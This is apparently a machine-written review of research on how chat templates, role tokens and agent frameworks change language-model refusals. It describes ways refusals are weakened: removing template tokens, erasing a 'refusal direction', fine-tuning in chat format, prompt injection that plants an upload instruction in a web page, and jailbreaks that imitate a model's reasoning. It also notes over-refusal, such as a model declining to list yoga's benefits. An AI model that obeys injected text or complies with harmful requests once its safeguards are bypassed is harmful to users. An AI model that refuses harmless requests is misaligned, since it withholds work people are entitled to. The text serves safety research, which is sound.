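# How message formats, role tokens and agent frameworks change when language models refuse

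## How a request reaches a model, and what an agent framework adds

Developers train most large language models to refuse some requests, for example a request for a defamatory article or for help with a fraud. A refusal is usually a short text in which the model declines and perhaps gives a reason. Much of the training uses conversations, in which a person asks, the model answers, and special markers show where each turn starts and stops. But models now do a good deal of their work inside agent frameworks: software that hands a model instructions, tools and some form of memory, and calls it over and over while it works through a task. (Some writers call this software a scaffold or a harness.)

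The same request can look very different to a model in these two settings. Researchers have found that this can make refusals rarer or more frequent, and that a model can refuse in words while carrying out the request. It is therefore unclear whether safety training done in one framework still works when the same model runs in another. The input a model receives in each framework helps explain why.

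### From a list of messages to one sequence

All language models, including chat models, continue a sequence of tokens, which are units of text, mostly words and pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, written for users of the company's model software, explains that the chat a person sees on the screen is represented as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A chat template turns this list into a single token sequence.

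The template goes through the list in order. For each message, it typically writes a token that opens the turn, the name of the role, the content, and a token that closes the turn. At the end, it usually adds the opening of an empty assistant turn. Without this, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. After the model replies, the software adds the reply to the list, and when the next message arrives, the whole list goes through the template again. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* points out that the model keeps no memory of the conversation between calls and reads all of it each time.

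Role tokens are special tokens that mark whose turn begins or ends. A model may have very few of them. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, all but three of which come from ordinary text. Those three mark the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn.

Four roles are common. The system role carries standing directions, usually from whoever deploys the model. The user role carries the person's messages and the assistant role carries the model's own. The tool role carries whatever a program sent back after the model asked for it to run. These labels also imply a ranking. Instructions from different sources can conflict, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives each instruction a level of authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company trains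 its models towards these rules, though its production models do not yet fully reflect them. A sentence in a system message should therefore count for more than the same sentence in a tool's output, provided the model gets the source right. (Role tokens may not be its only clue to that, since writing style can also suggest a speaker.)

### One request in four forms

Take a harmless request: "What is the temperature in Paris?"

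As raw text, the sequence contains only those six words and a question mark. Nothing marks them as a request from anyone, so a model could reasonably continue with an answer, a second question, or a paragraph from a travel guide.

The template of Qwen3, a model family from 2025, puts a turn-opening token, the word "user" and a line break before the question. After the question, it adds a turn-closing token and the opening of an empty assistant turn. These additions mark the question as the user's and show that the assistant's reply comes next. Qwen3 has no default system message, so the template adds no other content.

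Meta's Llama 3 family uses different marks. One token starts the whole text, and a pair of header tokens encloses each role name. Templates can also add text that the user didn't type. When Hugging Face rendered a chat without a system message using the Llama 3.2 template, the template added one at the start, giving the model's knowledge cutoff and the current date. The template for SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, adds a sentence that names the model and describes it as a helpful assistant.

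When the question goes through an agent framework that runs Qwen3, the sequence opens with a system turn. This turn contains the framework's own instructions, a machine-readable description of each available function (say, one that looks up temperatures and takes a place and a unit), and directions for writing a tool call. The question comes next, in its user turn, followed by an assistant turn with the call that the model has already made. The call consists of a function name and arguments in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. Hugging Face's *Tool use* stresses that the model cannot run anything itself; it only writes the call as text, and the surrounding software runs the function and appends the result. Here the result is the number 22, which appears between two tags in another turn, followed by an empty assistant turn. The question's six words are intact, but they make up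 a small part of the sequence, and the last content before the model's answer is now a program's output.

### Five layers at which formats differ

It is useful to pull these differences apart, because an experiment may change one of them or all of them at once.

1. Turn markers are the tokens that open and close turns. They can differ even between close relatives: Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model, yet one encloses user messages in instruction tags and the other puts a speaker label before every turn. With the wrong tokens, Hugging Face warns, such models would perform drastically worse.

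2. Role assignment is the choice of label for each piece of text. Qwen3's template places tool results in a user turn. Meta's *Llama 3.1* gives them a role of their own, with the odd name "ipython". In Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, they sit inside the model's own turn. An instruction hidden in a web page would thus arrive under three different labels in three model families. Earlier Gemma models had no system role at all, since Google designed them for two roles, user and model.

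3. Tool descriptions and call syntax cover several choices. Chat Bricks, a library for building templates, separates the place of the tool list, the notation of that list, the form of a call and the form of a result. Meta's Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, does not use JSON for its calls. vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B* shows it writing them as tagged text, in messages addressed to a tool, to the user or to itself. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, describes a coding agent that skips built-in tool calling altogether and picks commands out of the model's plain text.

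4. Wrapper text is what the framework writes around a request or a tool's output. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists what OpenAI's coding agent inserts ahead of the user's first message. A message in the "developer" role, which ranks between system and user, describes file permissions, network access and when to ask for approval. Another, in the user role, gives the working directory and the command shell. Other frameworks place the request inside a larger text: the settings in CooperBench's *Agent config* include a template of task instructions with a slot for the task description.

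5. The loop is the series of repeated calls. Codex runs each tool call that the model requests, appends the output and calls the model again, until the model writes a message to the user instead. Bolin notes that one turn could include hundreds of tool calls. Each call is another point at which a model might refuse or go on, with a longer history in front of it. When that history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

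The tool layer can disturb behaviour unrelated to tools. Meta advises developers to remove tool instructions from ordinary conversations with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, because that model cannot reliably hold a conversation alongside them. A model's format can also change. In *Preserve the correct ordering of content and tool calls*, yzong-rh proposed a template fix for a Gemma 4 model that moves an assistant's visible text from after the tool results to before the tool calls. The same messages would then produce a different input sequence for the same model.

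### How developers train refusals

In supervised training, developers pair harmful requests with answers that decline them, and adjust the model's weights so that those answers become more probable. Write $x$ for the conversation, $T$ for the chat template, $y$ for the wanted answer and $\theta$ for the weights. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta\big(y \mid T(x)\big).$$

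*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reviews safety training methods for models that reason before answering, which differ in where the training answers come from. One method uses short stock refusals, which restore refusal but can greatly reduce reasoning ability. Another copies long safety reasoning from a stronger model. In a third, the model writes its own refusals under an added instruction, a second model filters them, and the first model is trained on the rest.

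In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to $T(x)$ instead of being given a fixed one. A grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can combine the two methods. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), researchers first taught a refusal pattern to models that handle images and text, then applied reinforcement learning. This worked better across various benchmarks than reinforcement learning alone.

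Both methods shape what the model does on sequences that $T$ produces. If an agent framework produces $T'(x)$ instead, the model's answer depends on how the training generalises, since $T'(x)$ does not appear in the formula above. Some of the training will probably carry over because the weights are the same. Researchers have to measure how much carries over (the retained gain).

There is reason to expect gaps, because models learn surface features of their training examples along with the substance. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) gives a small example. In one part of the training data, 65.2% of the answers ended by expressing hope that the reply helps. The trained model ended 20.0% of its safe answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals) the same way, while two models trained on other data never did.

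*Mood Matters* (2026) gives evidence that grammar affects whether a model refuses. Researchers found an internal feature that encodes the form of a sentence. Amplifying it could make models refuse harmful requests that were not commands, and suppressing it partly removed refusals of harmful commands. They concluded that safety training had taught models to imitate refusal on familiar sentence forms. More varied training sentences substantially reduced the effect, which suggests that it comes partly from narrow training data and that developers can reduce it. Chat markers may work in a similar way. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that removing turn or role tokens can change how safely a model answers.

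### Counting refusals and counting harm

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Researchers need separate rates for harmful and harmless requests, because a combined rate doesn't show which kind the model declined. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal, or false refusal. The wording of the training data seems to matter here too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split safety answers into the statement that declines and the rationale that explains why, and found that the statement contributed significantly to false refusals.

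Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases that end in a harmful result, which each study defines for itself. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, ASR is the share of answers that a classifier judges to have got past refusal. For an agent, ASR may be the share of harmful tasks it completes, so a low rate can mean that the agent was unable to finish the tasks rather than that it refused them.

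An invented count shows how far the two measures can drift apart. Give two agents the same 100 harmful tasks:

| | Refused | Tried and failed | Completed | Refusal rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70 | 10 | 20 | 70% | 20% |
| Agent B | 10 | 70 | 20 | 10% | 20% |

The two agents have the same ASR. With better tools and more steps, however, B's ASR could rise to 90% without B becoming any more willing to comply, while A's could reach only 30%. A comparison of frameworks based on ASR alone would miss this difference, and frameworks vary a great deal in how well they help a model complete tasks.

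Scores on ordinary tasks help a little in interpreting attack success rates (ASR). Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports ASR and utility, the score on ordinary tasks, for three recent models on a test derived from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page or a tool's output, so that the model obeys them. Qwen3.6-27B had an ASR of 40.3% and a utility score of 92.7, Gemma 4 31B had 25.6% and 90.8, and Muse Glimmer had 28.4% and 94.2. The utility scores are so close that differences in general ability are unlikely to explain the gaps in ASR. None of these numbers is a refusal rate, because a model can defeat an injection by ignoring the planted text and carrying on with its task.

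In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted refusals by searching answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This catches memorised refusals but cannot show whether the rest of the answer is harmful, so they used a second model, Llama Guard 2, to judge harm separately. The problem is worse with agents, because the same reply can contain an apology and a harmful tool call.

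### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues were after something inside the model, and their paper is the origin of what researchers now call the refusal direction. While a model processes text, each token has an activation at each layer, which is a long list of numbers, or vector. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation over a set of harmful prompts and $\nu$ the mean over harmless ones, both taken at the same layer and token position. The refusal direction is the difference, scaled to length one:

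$$\hat r = \frac{\mu - \nu}{\lVert \mu - \nu \rVert}.$$

The team used 128 training prompts of each kind. They computed a candidate direction at every layer and every template token after the instruction, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on further prompts with little effect on other behavior. They erased this direction by replacing each activation $x$ with $x - \hat r \hat r^{\mathsf T} x$, which made 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding the unscaled difference $\mu - \nu$ made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

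The measurement depends on a chat template, since the tokens after the instruction are template tokens. Later papers use similar settings. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reads activations at the final instruction tokens, such as Llama 2's closing instruction tag. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 prompts of each kind, all single-turn chats with a one-line system prompt. In an agent framework, tool calls and results may come between the request and the point where the model decides whether to refuse. A weak signal at that point could mean that the model has not detected the harm, or that the refusal direction was taken from the wrong position.

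It may also blend recognizing harm with refusing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the open model GPT-OSS encodes harmfulness and refusal separately, in nearly perpendicular directions (a cosine of 0.16, where 0 is a right angle). A model could therefore register harm and still not refuse. The study found evidence that refusal draws on the harm signal in only two of its four models, so this link may vary by model family.

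The format still had some influence on refusal after a direct edit to the weights. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 2 7B, the model's attack success rate on HarmBench was 22.6% with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording alone does not explain the difference.

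## Experiments that change only the chat template

The most direct way to find out whether format affects refusal is to keep the request and the model the same and edit only the template. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues did this in September 2026 for *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took three small open models with safety training (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B) and gave each one the harmful requests from HarmBench in five formats. One was the full chat template. Two others lacked some of its tokens: either the markers for the boundaries of the text and its turns, or the role markers. A fourth, the plain format, had no special tokens and introduced the request in ordinary words as an instruction that needs a response. The fifth was the request alone. ASR, in percent, was:

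| Input format | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.2 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| No text or turn boundaries | 16.4 | 15.7 | 32.4 |
| No role markers | 22.3 | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| Plain format | 35.4 | 17.8 | 33.9 |
| Request alone | 35.7 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

Every edit made every model less safe, but the effects varied by model. Llama's ASR roughly tripled without the chat structure, while Gemma's rose by about six points at most. Qwen's ASR was highest without role markers and about a third lower than that with no template at all. A damaged template may be less familiar to a model than a missing one, since most pretraining text has no chat markers. No single kind of token accounts for refusal in all three models. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, the researchers compared only the full template with the plain format, which raised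 ASR by roughly four to nine points.

These numbers show a loss of safety, but not how much of the gain from safety training remained. To measure that, the researchers would also have needed to test the same models from before their safety training in the same formats.

Models sometimes produce repetitive or broken text when they receive an unfamiliar format, and scoring methods can also mistake this text for harmful compliance. *ASCII Attack* (2026) found that guard models (classifiers that flag harmful content) scored such text as unsafe. Searching for refusal phrases was worse. Because broken text contains no refusal phrases, this method put the template's effect at 52.5 points, three to six times any effect that judges found. Budathoki and colleagues used HarmBench's own classifier instead of a phrase search, which should help, but broken text could still explain some of the increase.

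Researchers knew before 2026 that refusals could be sensitive to templates. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that changing one character in the template could undo refusals in most of the eight open models tested, though it hardly affected Llama 2 and Llama 3. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that departing from the expected chat format weakened safety in eight open and closed models, although some open models stayed fairly safe under another model's template. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the proper template lowered harmful compliance in one Llama model but raised it in one Qwen model.

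Trained habits other than refusal also depend on the template. *As a Language Model* (2026) removed it from eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The rate of disclaimers in what the models said about themselves fell from 0.53 to 0.36, and the rate of answers in which they spoke as if from experience rose from 0.01 to 0.15. This suggests that the template helps call up the whole assistant character, which includes refusing.

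### Harmless training in two formats

Templates also matter during training. Developers often make small models by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". Budathoki and colleagues paired each of their three small models with a larger related model (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B or Qwen2.5 7B). They trained the students on about 11,400 examples from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions with answers. The students already refused most harmful requests, so the experiment tested how often they would still refuse after training on harmless data.

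The training loss gave equal weight to two goals:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{CE}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{KD}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary supervised loss on the reference answers, and $L_{\text{KD}}$ measures how far the student's token probabilities are from the teacher's. The researchers ran the training once in each model's chat template and once in the plain format, with the same data. They then tested all the students in the chat template, since that is how people normally use such models. ASR, again in percent, changed as follows:

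| Student and test | Before | After plain-format training | After chat-format training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

Chat-format training did more damage in every row. The size of the damage depended heavily on the test. Gemma's ASR more than tripled on SORRY-Bench but rose by only eight points on HarmBench, while Llama's big increase was on HarmBench.

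Chat-format training also taught the students more. Gemma's average score on ordinary instructions (ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers) rose from 22.4 to 30.2, against 23.6 after plain-format training. So the plain-format students may have stayed safer partly because training changed their behavior in chat less. The researchers reject this explanation because the plain-format Llama student was less useful than a Llama model fine-tuned in chat format without a teacher, yet also less safe on HarmBench (an attack success rate of 29.8% against 22.5%). But the 29.8% looks like an outlier. With two other measures of distance from the teacher, the plain-format student's attack success rate was about 12.5%, almost the same as before training, while the chat-format student's was still about 26.5%. The difference between formats therefore seems real, but the argument against the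 simpler explanation is weak.

The test format matters as well. The researchers repeated the SORRY-Bench test in the plain format:

| Student | Before | After plain-format training | After chat-format training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 35.2 | 50.6 | 54.4 |
| Gemma | 19.9 | 41.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen | 44.9 | 57.7 | 54.1 |

Plain-format training weakened refusals by 13 to 21 points, but on this benchmark the damage hardly showed in the chat template. Chat-format training weakened refusals in both formats. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to run one model in several agent frameworks, because a safety test that used only the chat template would have shown almost no damage in the plain-format students.

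### The student's format, the teacher's, or both

Student and teacher do not have to read the same format. For Llama and Gemma, Budathoki and colleagues also let one of the two read chat text while the other read plain text, and tested the resulting students in the chat template as before:

| Student reads | Teacher reads | Llama, HarmBench | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
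|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 29.8 | 27.4 | 14.3 | 19.2 |
| Chat | Plain | 13.4 | 28.3 | 12.8 | 18.3 |
| Plain | Chat | 11.4 | 26.4 | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8 | 30.9 | 19.6 | 51.4 |

The paper concludes from the two middle rows of the table that the student's format is the main driver of the damage. Giving only the student a chat format raised ASR by 1.2 to 2.3 points over the untrained student, while giving only the teacher a chat format changed it by less than a point in either direction. These differences are tiny, and on Gemma's HarmBench score the two rows are a quarter of a point apart, which is four test cases out of 1,600. The paper also calls matched chat distillation the primary source of the loss. The table supports that conclusion much better than the one about the student, because the large losses appear almost entirely when both models read chat text.

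Another result casts doubt on whether the student's format is enough. Half of the distillation loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. When Gemma was trained on that half alone, in chat format, its SORRY-Bench ASR reached 53.2%. When a plain-format teacher supplied the other half, the ASR stayed at 18.3%. The mismatched teacher therefore prevented most of the damage, possibly by holding back learning in general. The comparison includes only safety scores, so it can't show whether that was the reason.

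### Training under one template and testing under another

The paper builds on an earlier experiment without teachers. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in five formats and tested each resulting model in all five. For the safety test they wrote DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful when GPT-4 gave the answer the worst of five harm scores.

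Three of the formats used Llama's chat markers. One had nothing else, one added the task wording of Alpaca (an instruction dataset), and one added a safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful while staying safe. ASR on DirectHarm4, in percent, was:

| Trained in | Tested in bare chat | Tested with task wording | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
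| Bare chat | 11.0 | 20.5 | 1.1 |
| Task wording | 8.1 | 46.4 | 1.0 |
| Safety prompt | 6.8 | 18.9 | 18.1 |

In each column, the model trained in the test's format has the highest ASR. Training on harmless math problems in a given format made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests in that format. Most surprisingly, training with the safety prompt made the prompt much less effective, raising ASR in the last column from zero to 18.1%. Leaving the prompt out of training and adding it only for the test kept ASR to 1.1%. That model solved 30.0% of the math problems, slightly fewer than the 33.5% solved with the safety prompt in both training and testing, and far more than the 6.5% solved before any fine-tuning.

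Lyu and colleagues recommend this arrangement and call it "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". It also reduced the loss of safety in Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested with the safety prompt, its ASR was 27.0% after training with that prompt and 4.5% after training in bare chat. But a mismatch between training and testing does not guarantee safety. In the table above, the model trained in bare chat did worse when tested with task wording than when tested in bare chat. And when GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested in bare chat, its ASR was higher after training with the safety prompt (36.3%) than after training in bare chat (22.8%).

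Lyu and colleagues also tested whether developers could avoid the problem by mixing refusals into the training data. They added 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers, in the same template as the math problems. On DirectHarm4, which contains similar requests, ASR fell to between 0% and 3.5%. They then wrote 100 requests that begin like a math problem and end by asking for something harmful. The original model had an ASR of at most 4% on these in the three chat formats. The model trained and tested with the safety prompt had an ASR of 38% without the added refusals and 12% with them. The model trained in bare chat and given the safety prompt only for the test had an ASR of 4% or 5%, whether or not its training data included refusals. The added refusals evidently taught the model to refuse harmful requests in a familiar style, but protected it less well against harmful requests in an unfamiliar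 one.

Budathoki and colleagues confirmed part of this on newer models. Ordinary fine-tuning in chat format took Gemma 2 9B from 12.1% to 46.4% on SORRY-Bench, while fine-tuning in the plain format left it at 12.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, the figures were 8.7% before fine-tuning, 15.7% after chat-format training and 8.6% after plain-format training. They advise training in the plain format and deploying in the chat template, which is close to what Lyu and colleagues recommend. They add that this is unusual in practice and that nobody has shown it works beyond harmless instruction data.

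They also tried mixing the formats. With half of the examples in each, Gemma got nearly all of the gain on ordinary tasks (29.6, against 30.2 with chat alone), and its SORRY-Bench ASR was 38.9% instead of 51.4%. That is better than chat alone and still twice the figure for plain-format training. (Training across several agent frameworks is a larger version of the same idea.)

### Why a few tokens could matter so much

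Lyu and colleagues say they do not understand well why changing the template preserves safety. Research on the start of the answer and on the tokens just before it suggests partial explanations.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When they gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat, 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its answer with a suitable refusal phrase. Language models naturally continue a refusal once it has started, so a model can look safe just because it has learned to start its answers with one.

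To find out where safety training had changed the model, they compared it with the base model at each position $k$ of a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' predictions for the next token differ, was high for the first few tokens and much lower after them. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the predictions for the first tokens shifted most, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

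If refusal depends so much on the first few tokens of the answer, the template matters because its last tokens come right before them. A different ending can change which first word is most likely. Once the answer has started as something other than a refusal, the model has had little training that would lead it back to one.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, looked at those last template tokens in six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They call everything between the end of the request and the start of the answer the template region. Their first measurement used attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. For a region $R$ of the input, they computed

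$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}},$$

where $\alpha_R$ is the average attention that the final input token pays to that region. Harmful requests tended to shift attention away from the request and towards the template region. In one part of Llama 3 8B, for example, attention moved from the word "tea" in a harmless request to the role name "assistant" when the request was harmful.

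Attention alone doesn't prove that the template region affects the decision, so Leong and colleagues also intervened. They ran the model on a harmful request but replaced some of its internal values with those from a harmless request of the same length. Replacing the values of a small number of attention heads in the template region made the model's internal state look much more like compliance. The same replacement within the request had a much smaller effect.

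This is good evidence that the models gather information about harm in the template region before they answer, but it doesn't show that they need any particular marker there. The region comes after the request, so its tokens can hold a summary of everything before them, and a model without those tokens may be able to form the summary somewhere else. That would fit the results for Gemma 2 2B, which stayed fairly safe when it received the request alone.

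*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) provides further support by adding role tokens instead of removing them. Models that are partway through a harmful answer rarely stop by themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time once 100 tokens of a harmful answer were in place. But when the researchers inserted the tokens that open an assistant turn into the middle of the answer, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. In open models from several families, a simple classifier using the activations at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. Role tokens may therefore prompt a model to reassess the conversation. Agent frameworks could affect how often this happens, since only some templates open a new assistant turn after every tool result.

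Budathoki and colleagues measured how much distillation changed each student's refusal direction, using the cosine similarity between the directions before and after, where 1 means no change. After plain-format training, the similarity was 0.97 to 0.99. After chat-format training, it was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama, and harmful and harmless requests were harder to tell apart along the refusal direction. They attribute this to repeated harmless answers in chat format weakening the link between chat markers and refusing.

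The models' behavior matches this only loosely. After plain-format training, Llama's refusal direction was almost the same as before (0.97), but its HarmBench ASR had risen by 17.6 points. The researchers took all these measurements in the chat template, so they could not detect the losses that the plain-format students showed in the plain format. Tools may also affect the refusal direction.

### Small models and closed templates

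Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, several of them years old. Within that range, larger models were not reliably more robust. Chat-format fine-tuning raised the SORRY-Bench ASR by 34 points for Gemma 2 9B and 37 points for the 2B version, and on HarmBench the increase was greater for the larger model (10 points against 2). These results may not hold for the far larger models of 2026, which have had much more varied training and may handle unfamiliar formats better. No study from this year seems to have repeated the template edits on them.

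Part of the reason is that companies with closed models usually apply the chat template on their own servers, so outside researchers can't remove a turn marker or swap one template for another. Researchers can usually still choose the role in which each piece of text appears.

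## Moving text between system, user, assistant and tool roles

In the chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec, root rules rank highest and come only from the document itself and its detailed policies. System, developer and user messages follow in that order, and guidelines that context can override rank below them. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority. A model should treat a tool's output as information and ignore any instructions in it, unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

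Refusing harmful requests works differently. Most root rules are prohibitions, and no message can lift them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a system message tells the model to ignore all safety policies for a test, and the correct answer to a prohibited request is still a refusal. So a role should affect whose instructions a model follows, but not whether it does something that a root rule forbids:

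| Where the text appears | Harmless instruction | Request that a root rule forbids |
|---|---|---|
| System or developer message | Follow it | Refuse |
| User message | Follow it unless a higher message conflicts | Refuse |
| Tool result | Ignore it unless a higher message delegates authority | Do not carry it out |

### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of training in 2024, under the name "instruction hierarchy". Their original order had only three levels: system, user and tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking formally. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the set of responses that the higher roles still allow, and $C_i$ the set that the next role's instructions allow. Then

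$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if this set is not empty,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A user can narrow what the system message allows but not widen it. If the system message includes an instruction to keep a PIN secret, a user can still get the model to answer in French, but not to reveal the PIN.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks of this kind. Each task had a simple rule in a high-ranked role and code that checked whether the reply followed it. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule, and revised them against its current version during training. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The success rate of paid human testers, who could keep adjusting their attacks, fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task.

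The training also improved refusals, although its tasks left out jailbreaks because code cannot grade them reliably. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Guo and colleagues suspect the model learned to treat a harmful user request as a conflict with a higher-ranked policy. If so, the gain may depend on keeping the policy in the system message and the request in the user message. An agent framework that leaves out the policy, or puts the task in the system message, removes the conflict. The training also needed harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without them, the average helpfulness score on the safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

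Other models follow the ranking much less reliably. A system message usually comes first, has its own role and reads like a policy, so any of these could explain its influence. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated them by moving identical instructions around in 14 open models. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, an operator's policy at the start of the system message won fewer conflicts than the same labeled text at the start of a user message. This held for every model, by 6 to 49 percentage points. (Chat templates also write the tool descriptions into the system turn, which may be part of the reason.)

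Qwen 3 models followed a policy at the start of the system message over conflicting later instructions 6% to 17% of the time, while OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained on the ranking, did so 63% and 76% of the time. These percentages count only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions. The "refusal" scenarios test only whether a model will run a harmless action that a policy restricts.

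### Measuring which role a model perceives

A model that follows instructions in a web page may have recognized the source but disregarded the ranking of roles, or it may have mistaken the page's text for the user's. Its behavior looks the same in both cases. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) introduces a tool called a role probe to distinguish them.

To train one, they took ordinary web text that contained no conversation and placed each passage inside the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. (The reasoning role holds what a model writes to itself before answering.) They ran all the versions through the model and recorded its activations at every token. Then they trained a linear classifier to name the role from the activation. Since the text was the same in all five versions, the classifier could only learn the effect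 of the tags. For a token $t$ with activation $h_t$, the probe gives a probability for each role, for example

$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t).$$

The first test used a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the reasoning text an average 85% probability of being reasoning, and the user's and assistant's text 5% or less. The average for the reasoning text was still 83% when Ye and colleagues removed all the tags, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags. The probe was trained only on tags but responded to style, which suggests that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

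The same pattern appeared in 200 real conversations and four models. When user-written text was placed inside tool tags, its Userness was still 76% to 88%, and its probability of being tool output never exceeded 20%. Agents face this situation whenever they read a web page containing text that sounds like a request.

Role confusion also predicted failures. In one experiment, an agent had to summarize a web page containing an instruction to upload a private file. The researchers varied the text around the instruction and measured the Userness of the instruction alone. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

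A second experiment used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of 313. The attack added text to the user's message that imitated a model's own reasoning. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the requests without the added text, but the attack succeeded about 60% of the time on average. When another model rephrased the added text to remove its characteristic style but keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. Across 626 attempts, the success rate ranged from 9% when the added text registered least strongly as reasoning to 90% when it registered most strongly.

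These relationships are strong, especially because the probe takes its reading before the model writes anything, but they don't fully establish the cause. Rephrasing a text can change more than its apparent source, and the probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt the probes for a Qwen and a Gemma model and used them to measure how much untrusted text registered as system text. Their AUROC scores (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation) were between 0.63 and 0.82, so such probes may be much less useful in some settings.

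Ye and colleagues found that the later text came in the input, the less it registered as system text, and that inserting system tags made no difference. They suggest this is why long system prompts lose influence. Agent frameworks often have very long system prompts.

### Ignoring an instruction and refusing a harmful one

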